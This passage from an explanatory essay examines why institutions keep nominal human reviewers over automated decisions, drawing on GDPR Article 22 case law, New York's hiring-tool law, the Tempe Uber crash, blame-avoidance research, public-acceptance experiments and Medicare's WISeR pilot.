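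The lenders argued that the missing checks were a technical fault, since most of the borrowers had stopped paying. They were probably right about most borrowers, but few borrowers contested their cases, so the affidavit was often the only evidence a judge saw. The lenders' records also gave some reason for doubt. The law professor Katherine Porter studied about 1,700 bankruptcies in 2008 and found that more than half of mortgage companies' claims lacked at least one required document.

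The robo-signer Stephan was easier to expose than a Cigna doctor. He had sworn that he knew the facts, so a lawyer defending a borrower in Maine could question him under oath and show that he did not. A medical director does not sign refusal letters under oath, and few patients will hire a lawyer over a $350 blood test.

### One word in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

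Read literally, "solely" lets an organization avoid all of these requirements by having an employee click to confirm the software's decision. If software alone refuses the roof claim, the customer can insist that a person look at it, but if an employee spends six seconds confirming the refusal, the customer loses the right to a real review.

Avoiding the rule can also save money. In the invented example of 100,000 decisions a month, six seconds of token review for each cost $10,000 and caught 250 errors. Suppose the institution instead let the software decide alone, and 2 percent of people asked for human review. Reviewing those 2,000 cases for half an hour each would cost $60,000. If half of those decisions were wrong and reviewers caught 60 percent of the errors, they would correct 600 decisions. Token review therefore saves the institution $50,000 a month but leaves 350 more people with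 a wrong decision.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automatic except that a person rubber-stamps the result. He examined self-driving cars, border searches that rely on airline passenger records, and social media moderation. Wagner argued that most rules assign responsibility either to a person or to a machine, so they may not cover an arrangement that mixes the two. He proposed judging the human's role by factors such as time, qualifications, access to information and authority to change the decision.

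European data protection authorities had already tried to close the gap. In guidance revised in 2018, they wrote that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the courts did not have to follow this interpretation.

### Which hiring tools New York counts

New York City began to enforce a law on hiring software in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", so an employer whose recruiters keep enough discretion does not need an audit.

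The city's rules define the phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. The law therefore applies to an employer that gives a software score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 35 percent and experience 25 percent. It no longer applies if the employer changes the score and the interview to 37.5 percent each, although the software matters almost as much as before. An employer whose recruiters follow the score may also describe it as one factor among several, and an outsider cannot easily check whether that is true.

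In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted audits, and 13 had posted notices to candidates. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing audit does not show that an employer broke the law. The employer may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or it may not use such a tool.

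The counts also don't measure how many employers keep a nominal recruiter in order to escape the law. Employers can also ignore the law at little risk. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, and the city relies heavily on complaints from candidates, who rarely know that software scored them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Poor enforcement could therefore explain many of the missing audits, though the definition makes them harder to investigate.

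### Two European courts look past the last click

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the word "solely" in Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and said the method was a trade secret. It also argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

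The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no protection, because SCHUFA would owe her no explanation and the lender would not know how the score worked. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. A bank employee's signature at the end of such a process therefore does not exempt the score from Article 22.

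SCHUFA responded that most of its clients considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. If that description satisfies the courts, lenders can return to the old arrangement by adding a paragraph to their policies. It is still unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the law to apply.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that human involvement in Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had closed the accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It said that people on its risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021, noting that at least two employees had to agree. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and that nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. It concluded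 that the drivers could rely on Article 22 and ordered Uber to give them information about the decisions. A court later ordered the company to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

The Uber ruling is more useful against symbolic review than the SCHUFA judgment, because it places the burden of proof on the company, which holds the evidence. A driver cannot know how long an employee spent on his file. However, a ruling by one national appeal court does not bind courts elsewhere, and the drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group.

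Neither ruling changed the text of Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it to state when organizations may use solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could rely on a contract to justify a solely automated decision even if a person could have made the same decision. The Commission kept the word "solely", so the question of what counts as human involvement would remain. But companies would have less reason to add a nominal reviewer if they could lawfully let software decide alone. Parliament and the member states had to agree before the change could take effect. In 2025, Britain replaced its own version of Article 22 with rules that depend on whether human involvement was meaningful.

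### The case for a clear line

Lawyers who advise companies can defend this by saying that every rule must draw a line somewhere. Nearly every modern decision uses some software, if only a spreadsheet or a search engine, so if Article 22 covered every decision that software influenced, a bank would need special grounds for almost everything it did. The word "solely" is at least clear enough for a company to plan around, whereas a company cannot know in advance whether a judge will find its reviewers' work meaningful. Lawyers can also argue that staying outside a rule is not in itself dishonest, just as a firm with 49 employees isn't cheating when a law applies only to firms with 50 or more.

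The comparison also shows why a click is a poor legal threshold. A firm with 49 employees is smaller than one with 50, but an insurer that adds six seconds of clicking makes the same decisions as before, and the person affected is no better off. A threshold works well if staying on the right side of it requires roughly the behaviour lawmakers wanted, and adding a click that costs ten cents a decision doesn't require that behaviour.

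The uncertainty is a drawback of the courts' approach, though. Drozd did not say how many seconds would have been enough, and the Amsterdam court gave no checklist. The SCHUFA test could even apply to careful lenders. A bank might have skilled staff who read every application and have full power to depart from the score, yet still agree with it 97 percent of the time because the score is good. An applicant could argue that such a bank "draws strongly" on the score, even though its reviewers would pass the test that Uber failed.

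Companies can reduce this uncertainty by recording what their reviewers saw, how long they took and what they were free to change. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, which helped journalists calculate the 1.2-second figure. A company that expects its records to show similarly brief reviews has a legal reason not to keep them.

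## A reviewer kept to take the blame

The records that help an employer defend its reviews in court can also be used to blame the reviewer when a decision turns out badly. If reporters or prosecutors ask who refused a sick man's claim, the insurer can point to the employee who clicked to refuse it, even if she had only two minutes to review it and no photographs. On this explanation, institutions keep a nominal reviewer because she will take criticism that would otherwise fall on the managers who set her workload or the vendor that sold the software.

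### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes people who take the blame for the failure of automated systems they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the person nearest to it. It can arise by accident or on purpose.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to two pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again.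 French investigators listed the sensors, the warnings and the training among the causes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Before the crash, Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish's explanation is that control had moved to the software while responsibility stayed with the pilot. An American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however little of the flight he controls by hand. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure. The insurer can create the same arrangement in its claims office without intending to, by accepting software that is right 95 percent of the time and expecting the reviewer to catch the rest. Any mistake she misses then counts as her failure,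 while the software still meets its specification.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians' only sign that something was wrong was that patients complained of pain. A moral crumple zone is therefore most likely after a sudden, public disaster in which the operator seems to have had a chance to intervene.

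Nominal reviewers are probably most useful as scapegoats where one error can make the news, as when a welfare agency's software rates a family as safe shortly before a child dies. Wrong insurance refusals are a much weaker example, because they come to light slowly and one at a time.

Reviewers are less useful for protecting an institution against claims for money. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff cause at work, and patients sued UnitedHealth and Cigna over nH Predict and PxDx. A reviewer's signature does more to deflect bad publicity and criminal charges. Elish writes about public perceptions of fault, mostly in the United States, and does not try to measure how often operators take the blame.

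### The test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

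The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and ignored her earlier positions each time it changed the label. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. Volvo's emergency braking was set to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, this braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations.

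That left Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two operators in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the notes easier and that the change let it run more cars. But the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she had no colleague to object if she picked up a phone.

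Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules called for dismissal. Because supervisors usually checked only after someone had reported a problem, they may have missed many more. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

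The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and failing to guard against their growing complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. It noted that people are very poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as automation improves.

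Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 the prosecutor handling the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but said the police should investigate Vasquez further. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor's office gave no further reasons. The case had gone to another county because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a safety campaign with Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

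Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because she had more control than the term suggests. She could have saved Herzberg by watching the road, but she chose to watch a show. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone could reasonably have responded in an instant, but the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

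Uber's managers had choices too. They relied on Vasquez alone to stay alert on a loop she had driven 73 times, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and did not watch the videos. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. Prosecutors may find it easier to prove one driver's recklessness than a crime based on decisions spread across many managers, but in this case they did not explain their reasoning.

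The Uber case is better evidence of where blame falls than of why a company creates the operator's job. It doesn't show that Uber kept an operator in the car so that she could take the blame, and the company had a plain safety reason to have someone there. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

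### Cover for the minister and for the caseworker

Government agencies have clearer reasons to arrange responsibility with blame in mind. The political scientist Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* (2011) that voters notice failures more than equally large successes, so politicians and officials often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. He writes that they can avoid blame by changing how they present events, who is responsible, or how they make decisions, for instance by following a fixed procedure so that nobody can fault their judgment.

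Human review of automated decisions can combine the last two. Suppose a ministry buys software that flags suspected benefit fraud, and a caseworker must sign before the agency stops a payment. If the agency wrongly stops hundreds of payments, the minister can point to the signatures and say that the software only advises and trained staff decide. The caseworker can say that she followed the recommendation of a tool her ministry had approved.

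The minister and the caseworker would both lose some of this protection if the review became real. A caseworker who used her own judgment would have to defend it, and a minister who checked whether caseworkers could disagree with the automated decision might learn that he could not fairly blame them. The arrangement can therefore last without anyone having planned it. It may still fail in a scandal, when the minister and the caseworker are likely to blame each other. Hood describes the tactics officials use, but not how often a human signature protects a minister from blame.

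### Bail judges with a recommendation to cite

There is better evidence that a recommendation protects the person who signs. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score when setting bail. For defendants with low or moderate scores, it recommended release without money bail and required judges who departed from this to give a reason. It made no such recommendation for high scores.

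In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright used this difference to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. She compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the line, before and after the law. Their predicted risk was almost the same, but after the law judges received a recommendation of leniency only for those below the line. The recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40 percent in these marginal cases. For example, if judges had previously been lenient with 25 of every 100 such defendants, they would now be lenient with 35.

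Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the damage a visible mistake could do to a judge's reputation. If a defendant commits a violent crime after his release, the newspapers may name the judge who let him go, but nobody finds out that a man kept in jail was harmless. A judge who cares about her reputation will therefore lean towards detention unless she can say that she followed the state's own tool.

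The result also shows that blame avoidance doesn't always make decisions harsher. The judges had been harsh partly to protect themselves, and a lenient recommendation gave them a safe way to stop. In the claims office, where the software sends the reviewer only refusals, the same motive would lead her to uphold them.

Albright observed judges' decisions but not their motives, so other explanations remain possible. A judge may have followed the recommendation to avoid writing a reason, or because she thought it reflected what the legislature wanted. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that judges drifted back towards their old habits. If the recommendation gave them protection from blame, that protection evidently did not outweigh everything else.

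### What mock jurors think of disagreement

Two experiments tested whether people blame a professional more for disagreeing with software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor treating a cancer patient. In each story, an AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

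When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor less harshly if he accepted the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect him in the same way. Participants seem to have considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI, and a doctor who rejected unusual advice met only the first criterion.

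Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist whose patient sued him for missing a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682 participants). Some participants read that an AI system had also examined the scan. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
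| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with having no AI, he fared much worse when the AI had contradicted him and only slightly better when it had agreed with him, and the second difference was small enough to be chance. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 73 percent to about half. The same information made much less difference in the cancer case.

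These results mean that a reviewer who disagrees and turns out to be wrong is more likely to be blamed if there is a proposal on file. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose she wants only to avoid losing a lawsuit, patients are equally likely to sue over either kind of mistake, and juries behave like Bernstein's participants. She should then override the software only when she is more than 59 percent sure that it is wrong in the brain bleed case (73 / (73 + 50)), and more than 55 percent sure in the cancer case. Without the extra blame, the threshold would be 50 percent.

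This shift is modest compared with the 98 percent in the claims office, which discovered wrong overrides far more often than wrong agreements. Jurors' attitudes alone would not make a reviewer agree with nearly everything, but they would matter more for someone who already had other reasons to agree. The calculation also generously assumes that real jurors would respond like the participants in the experiments, who answered questions online after reading short stories, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors.

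### A promise to pay if the oversight was not real

Companies that supply AI services could take on the risk themselves by promising to pay if their human oversight fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large such a penalty courts will enforce. This ceiling applies to a contract between a provider and its client, not to punishment of the employee who does the reviewing. In the model, oversight suffers when the ceiling is too low, and the ceiling is not a point above which penalties make oversight worse.

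A client cannot see whether the provider's staff could step in when the AI fails. But a provider whose reviewers only click through will have to compensate clients for failures much more often than one with capable reviewers. If the promised compensation is large enough, only a provider with capable reviewers will offer it, so the offer is evidence that the review is real.

The promised sum must be at least *v*/*θ*, where *v* is the value of the work and *θ* is the chance that the client can prove a failure. If clients can prove 85 percent of failures, the provider must promise about 1.18 times the value. Bauer assumes that failures are harder to prove when the tools that produce and check the work use the same AI model, because both tend to make the same mistakes. If sharing a model cuts *θ* by 30 percent, the required promise rises to about 1.68 times the value.

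Courts that enforce only compensation for the actual loss will always enforce less than this amount, since *θ* is less than one. Since a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, *Cavendish v Makdessi*, English courts can enforce a larger sum if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would recognize working human oversight as such an interest only if promises as large as the market expects courts to enforce could distinguish good providers from bad ones. Expectations then partly fulfil themselves. With his figures for England, if the market expects courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, the expected multiple rises to 4. If it expects less, the multiple falls to 1, and no provider can use a promise to show that its oversight is real. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could push the expected multiple below 1.77, and it would stay there after the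 insurers returned.

Bauer chose these numbers from legal sources and his own earlier work to illustrate the mechanism, and did not measure them. He simplified the court's decision to all or nothing and knows of no court that has recognized human oversight as a legitimate interest. He discloses that he runs a compliance firm.

The minimum promise, *v*/*θ*, is the simplest part of the model and the most useful here. If only 2 percent of wrong refusals come to light, the insurer would have to promise 50 times the value of each claim. Even a court that enforced penalties of up to four times the loss could support the minimum promise only where customers could prove at least a quarter of the failures. Where errors are as hard to find as in the 2 percent case, a contractual penalty cannot show that the review is real, however willing the insurer is to accept it.

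### Someone has to answer

Defenders of human sign-off can argue that somebody must be answerable, and that a person who may be punished will be more careful. Elish accepts the first point, since a machine cannot answer to society as a person can. She also notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer, so the rule that holds pilots responsible has at least not prevented that improvement. But that rule also gives the pilot final authority over the aircraft, and a reviewer who cannot pay a claim has no such authority.

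The second point is plausible if the reviewer can do something with her extra attention, and psychologists have tested it in laboratory tasks. But in Tempe the penalties already existed. Arizona law forbade drivers to watch videos, and Uber had dismissed people for using their phones. Neither stopped Vasquez, probably because nobody was looking. The cameras Uber installed afterwards made drivers much more likely to be caught, without making the punishment harsher.

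People other than the last person to click can also be answerable for an automated decision. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers in which, for example, a radiologist corrects individual AI reports, a designer watches for a decline in the system's accuracy, and a compliance officer can require the developers to retrain it. Each can answer for an assigned task. Under this division, Vasquez would still have answered for the television show, and a named manager would have answered for the unwatched videos and the empty passenger seat. FinCEN did something similar when it fined U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer.

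## The promise of a human as a way to win public acceptance

When an institution announces that software will help judge claims, visa applications or patients, it often adds that a human makes the final decision. According to this explanation, institutions say so mainly to make automation acceptable to people who would otherwise resist it. The review then only has to be real enough to make that statement true. This explanation overlaps with decoupling, but it is more about winning support for a new system than keeping up an old procedure.

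The promise costs the claims office very little money. It needs one sentence on its website and, if the reviewer spends six seconds on each file, about ten cents per decision. The promise is also hard to check, because customers never see the review screen. And it lets the office answer three objections at once. The office can tell customers who worry about errors that someone will catch mistakes, those who find it degrading to be judged by a machine that a person will consider their case, and those who want somebody to complain to that somebody decided. To answer these objections separately, the office would have to publish its error rate, give staff time to hear people out and name a manager who is responsible for mistakes.

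Human review also matches what people say they want. Three British studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* found that people prefer AI to advise politicians, citizens and experts rather than decide alone, and want it to have much less weight in the decision than any of them. In *Capable but Amoral*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) found that participants considered human experts more morally trustworthy but less capable than an AI equivalent. Having software advise and a person decide seems to offer the strengths of both.

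### Presence or control?

If people want a reviewer who can change the outcome, acceptance should rise as she gets more control, but if they mostly want reassurance, it should rise once a person is present and then level off.

Naomi Aoki (2021) concluded from an online experiment that the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" is important for public trust in AI. Participants in such an experiment read the assurance but cannot tell whether a reviewer has an afternoon for each case or six seconds. An institution could therefore gain any trust the assurance produces regardless of how much time it gives its reviewers.

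In December 2019, Horvath, James and colleagues showed 2,143 people in Britain pairs of systems for processing permits and asked which they preferred (*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, 2023). Each system combined an algorithm with an official. The researchers randomly varied how much of the decision the official made, how accurate the algorithm was, what an application cost, whether applicants could appeal and several other features, so they could estimate the effect of each separately. Everyone judged systems for work visas. Half also judged systems for parking permits based on where people lived, which left officials little discretion, and the other half judged systems for parking permits based on need, which left them a lot.

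The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the chance that people chose a system, or took away from it.

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official makes 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Official makes 50% instead of none | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Official makes 75% instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
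| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Of the nine figures for human involvement, only the 4-point rise for visas is statistically significant by the usual test. Accuracy mattered more than four times as much. The official's share made even less difference to how fair participants rated the systems.

At the lowest level of human involvement in this experiment, participants read that "an administrator processes the application" while the algorithm makes 100 percent of the decision, which is a fair description of a symbolic reviewer. The experiment therefore compared a powerless official with a powerful one, and people barely distinguished between them. It did not include a system with no official, so it doesn't show how they would have felt about one.

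Horvath and colleagues also expected a larger human share to make people more forgiving of systems that were expensive, inaccurate or secretive. They found little evidence of this, but their participants saw the accuracy rate and the right of appeal in a table. The researchers note that people outside an experiment may not have such information or look for it. The promise of a human reviewer may therefore persuade best when the institution publishes nothing else, because people then have nothing to weigh it against.

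*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) examines whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its forecasts themselves. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than people do. In the first study, 288 participants forecast how 20 real high school students had done on a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model that missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent did.

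A second study, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47 percent chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 percent chose it, and the differences between these three groups could be due to chance. Two percentiles is about a ninth of the model's average error, so an adjustment that small could do very little to correct a bad forecast. Participants with the 2-percentile limit changed forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

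This kind of control need not be a trick. Participants who had it made better forecasts and earned more, because more of them used a model that was better than their own judgment. The insurer's customer has no such control, so the participants are more like the claims staff, who may accept new software more readily if it comes with an override that they hardly ever use.

These experiments suggest that an institution gains little extra acceptance by giving its reviewer more control. If an insurer's customers are nearly as content with a six-second review of each file as with a half-hour one, the insurer can win most of the available goodwill at the lowest cost and has little commercial reason to pay for more. That would explain why institutions appoint reviewers but give them so little control.

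The evidence for this is limited. Neither study compared a system with no reviewer, one with a powerless reviewer and one with a capable reviewer in a single experiment. Both also collected their data before most people had used a chatbot, and no direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a new survey experiment on trust in automated decisions with 2,100 people in Hungary, but it was not meant to replicate either study.

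### Reassurance in place of scrutiny

Green argues that a promise of human oversight does harm because it replaces other checks. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person must keep discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. He first asks whether people can fill the role these policies give them.

A reviewer's click is enough to satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Letting reviewers overrule the software helps only if they know when to do so, and most of the research Green reviews suggests that they do not. Police in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as the matches really were. Judges in several American jurisdictions used their discretion mainly to detain defendants whom a tool had recommended releasing. Policies on "meaningful" input often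 call for explanations of the software's recommendations, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green mentions one partial exception, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors.

Green next argues that if people cannot provide the oversight, a policy requiring it lets an agency adopt software that it could not otherwise defend. Austria's employment service, for example, uses an algorithm to inform decisions about what help job seekers receive. The agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but answered public concern by calling it a mere "second opinion" that a person must review. The British Home Office similarly said that its immigration tool only makes suggestions. Green argues that describing software as precise conflicts with describing it as a mere second opinion, because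 the more precise it is, the less reason an agency has to expect staff to correct it.

Ten of Green's documents concern risk assessment tools that had met public opposition in American courts and child welfare offices, and all ten stress human discretion. This is consistent with agencies promising human involvement where people object, but Green chose the tools because they were controversial and has no comparable documents about uncontroversial ones.

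In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the promise of a human decision-maker persuaded the Wisconsin Supreme Court. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, on condition that they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and that one that does change sentences needs a better safeguard than the judge's freedom to ignore it. That freedom could still be a safeguard if a score properly changed some sentences and judges rejected it in others, but somebody would have to check whether judges reject the right scores. Instead of requiring such a check, the court required warnings to accompany each score.

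The same promise can shift blame to staff after a failure. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green's first step is well supported, at least for the kinds of oversight that researchers have tested. His second is a plausible reading of examples, but nobody has measured how much scrutiny a promise of human review prevents. The results of Horvath and colleagues suggest that such a promise does not easily satisfy ordinary citizens who are given the facts. It may work better on courts, legislators and agency heads, who decide whether a system is used and often need a reason to approve it.

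Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that experiments support the form of oversight it proposes. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already votes on surveillance technology in this way. An agency could still promise a human reviewer under such a rule, but it would first have to show that the reviewer catches errors.

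### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as using the language of human involvement to show a system in the best possible light without mentioning its possible drawbacks. The term is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company advertises its concern for the environment to distract from the damage it does.

They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop", which they trace to engineering. There, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to a machine, and the sensors pick up the result. A person inside that circuit sees the effect of what she does and can correct it. Software that proposes decisions usually has no such circuit. The insurer's refusal goes to the customer, and the employee who confirmed it seldom learns of its consequences. People also talk of keeping a colleague "in the loop" when they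 mean only keeping him informed. An institution can therefore use the phrase for a person who controls the outcome or for one who only receives a copy.

Wilson and colleagues advise readers who see the phrase to ask whether the person helps train the system or make decisions, what effect she is supposed to have, and what evidence there is of that effect. If she has no evident effect on decisions, they write, the claim is likely to be humanwashing. The questions are good, but this last rule is hasty, because a capable reviewer also has little visible effect when the software makes few mistakes. The paper makes an argument without new data, so it does not show how common humanwashing is.

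### What Medicare promised

A Medicare pilot programme came with a recent promise that outsiders can compare with the published record. Traditional Medicare had mostly avoided prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get approval before a patient has a treatment. Private insurers use it widely. Nearly three-quarters of people in a 2025 poll called it a "major" problem, according to KFF Health News' *AI Will Soon Have a Say in Approving or Denying Medicare Treatments*.

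In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, introduced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in six states. The programme covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. It is due to last six years, and six technology companies, one in each state, use AI to check requests against Medicare's rules. CMS had reason to act, because average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

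CMS pays the companies from the savings. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns money when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's criteria, and the amount depends on what Medicare would otherwise have spent. It earns nothing for an approval. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, reports that companies kept up to 25 percent of the savings and that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

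The agency answers this worry by promising that an appropriately licensed clinician will review every refusal to confirm that the request does not meet the criteria. Warren County, New Jersey, repeats this assurance to its residents in a list of questions and answers, which says that refusals "cannot be performed solely by technology".

Suppose a treatment would cost Medicare $2,000, and the company keeps 25 percent of that, or $500, if the treatment is refused. A clinician who costs $200 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing the refusal. The company pays the $50 for her time, because CMS makes it bear all the costs of processing requests. The company makes $450 if she upholds the refusal and loses $50 if she approves the treatment, so overriding the refusal costs it $500.

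CMS has safeguards against this. A company gets no payment for a refusal that a later request or an appeal overturns, it can earn only one payment per patient for each service, and it must handle any number of repeated requests at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can expel a company from the programme. These rules weaken the incentive but don't remove it. A refusal with an even chance of being overturned is still worth $250 on average, minus the cost of the reviews. Wrong refusals pay best when nobody contests them, and only an audit can make those unprofitable.

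### What outsiders can check

Much has been published about the effects of WISeR, but very little about the clinicians. An October 2026 research letter compared the six states with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months spinal injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other covered services by 19.5 percent. Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

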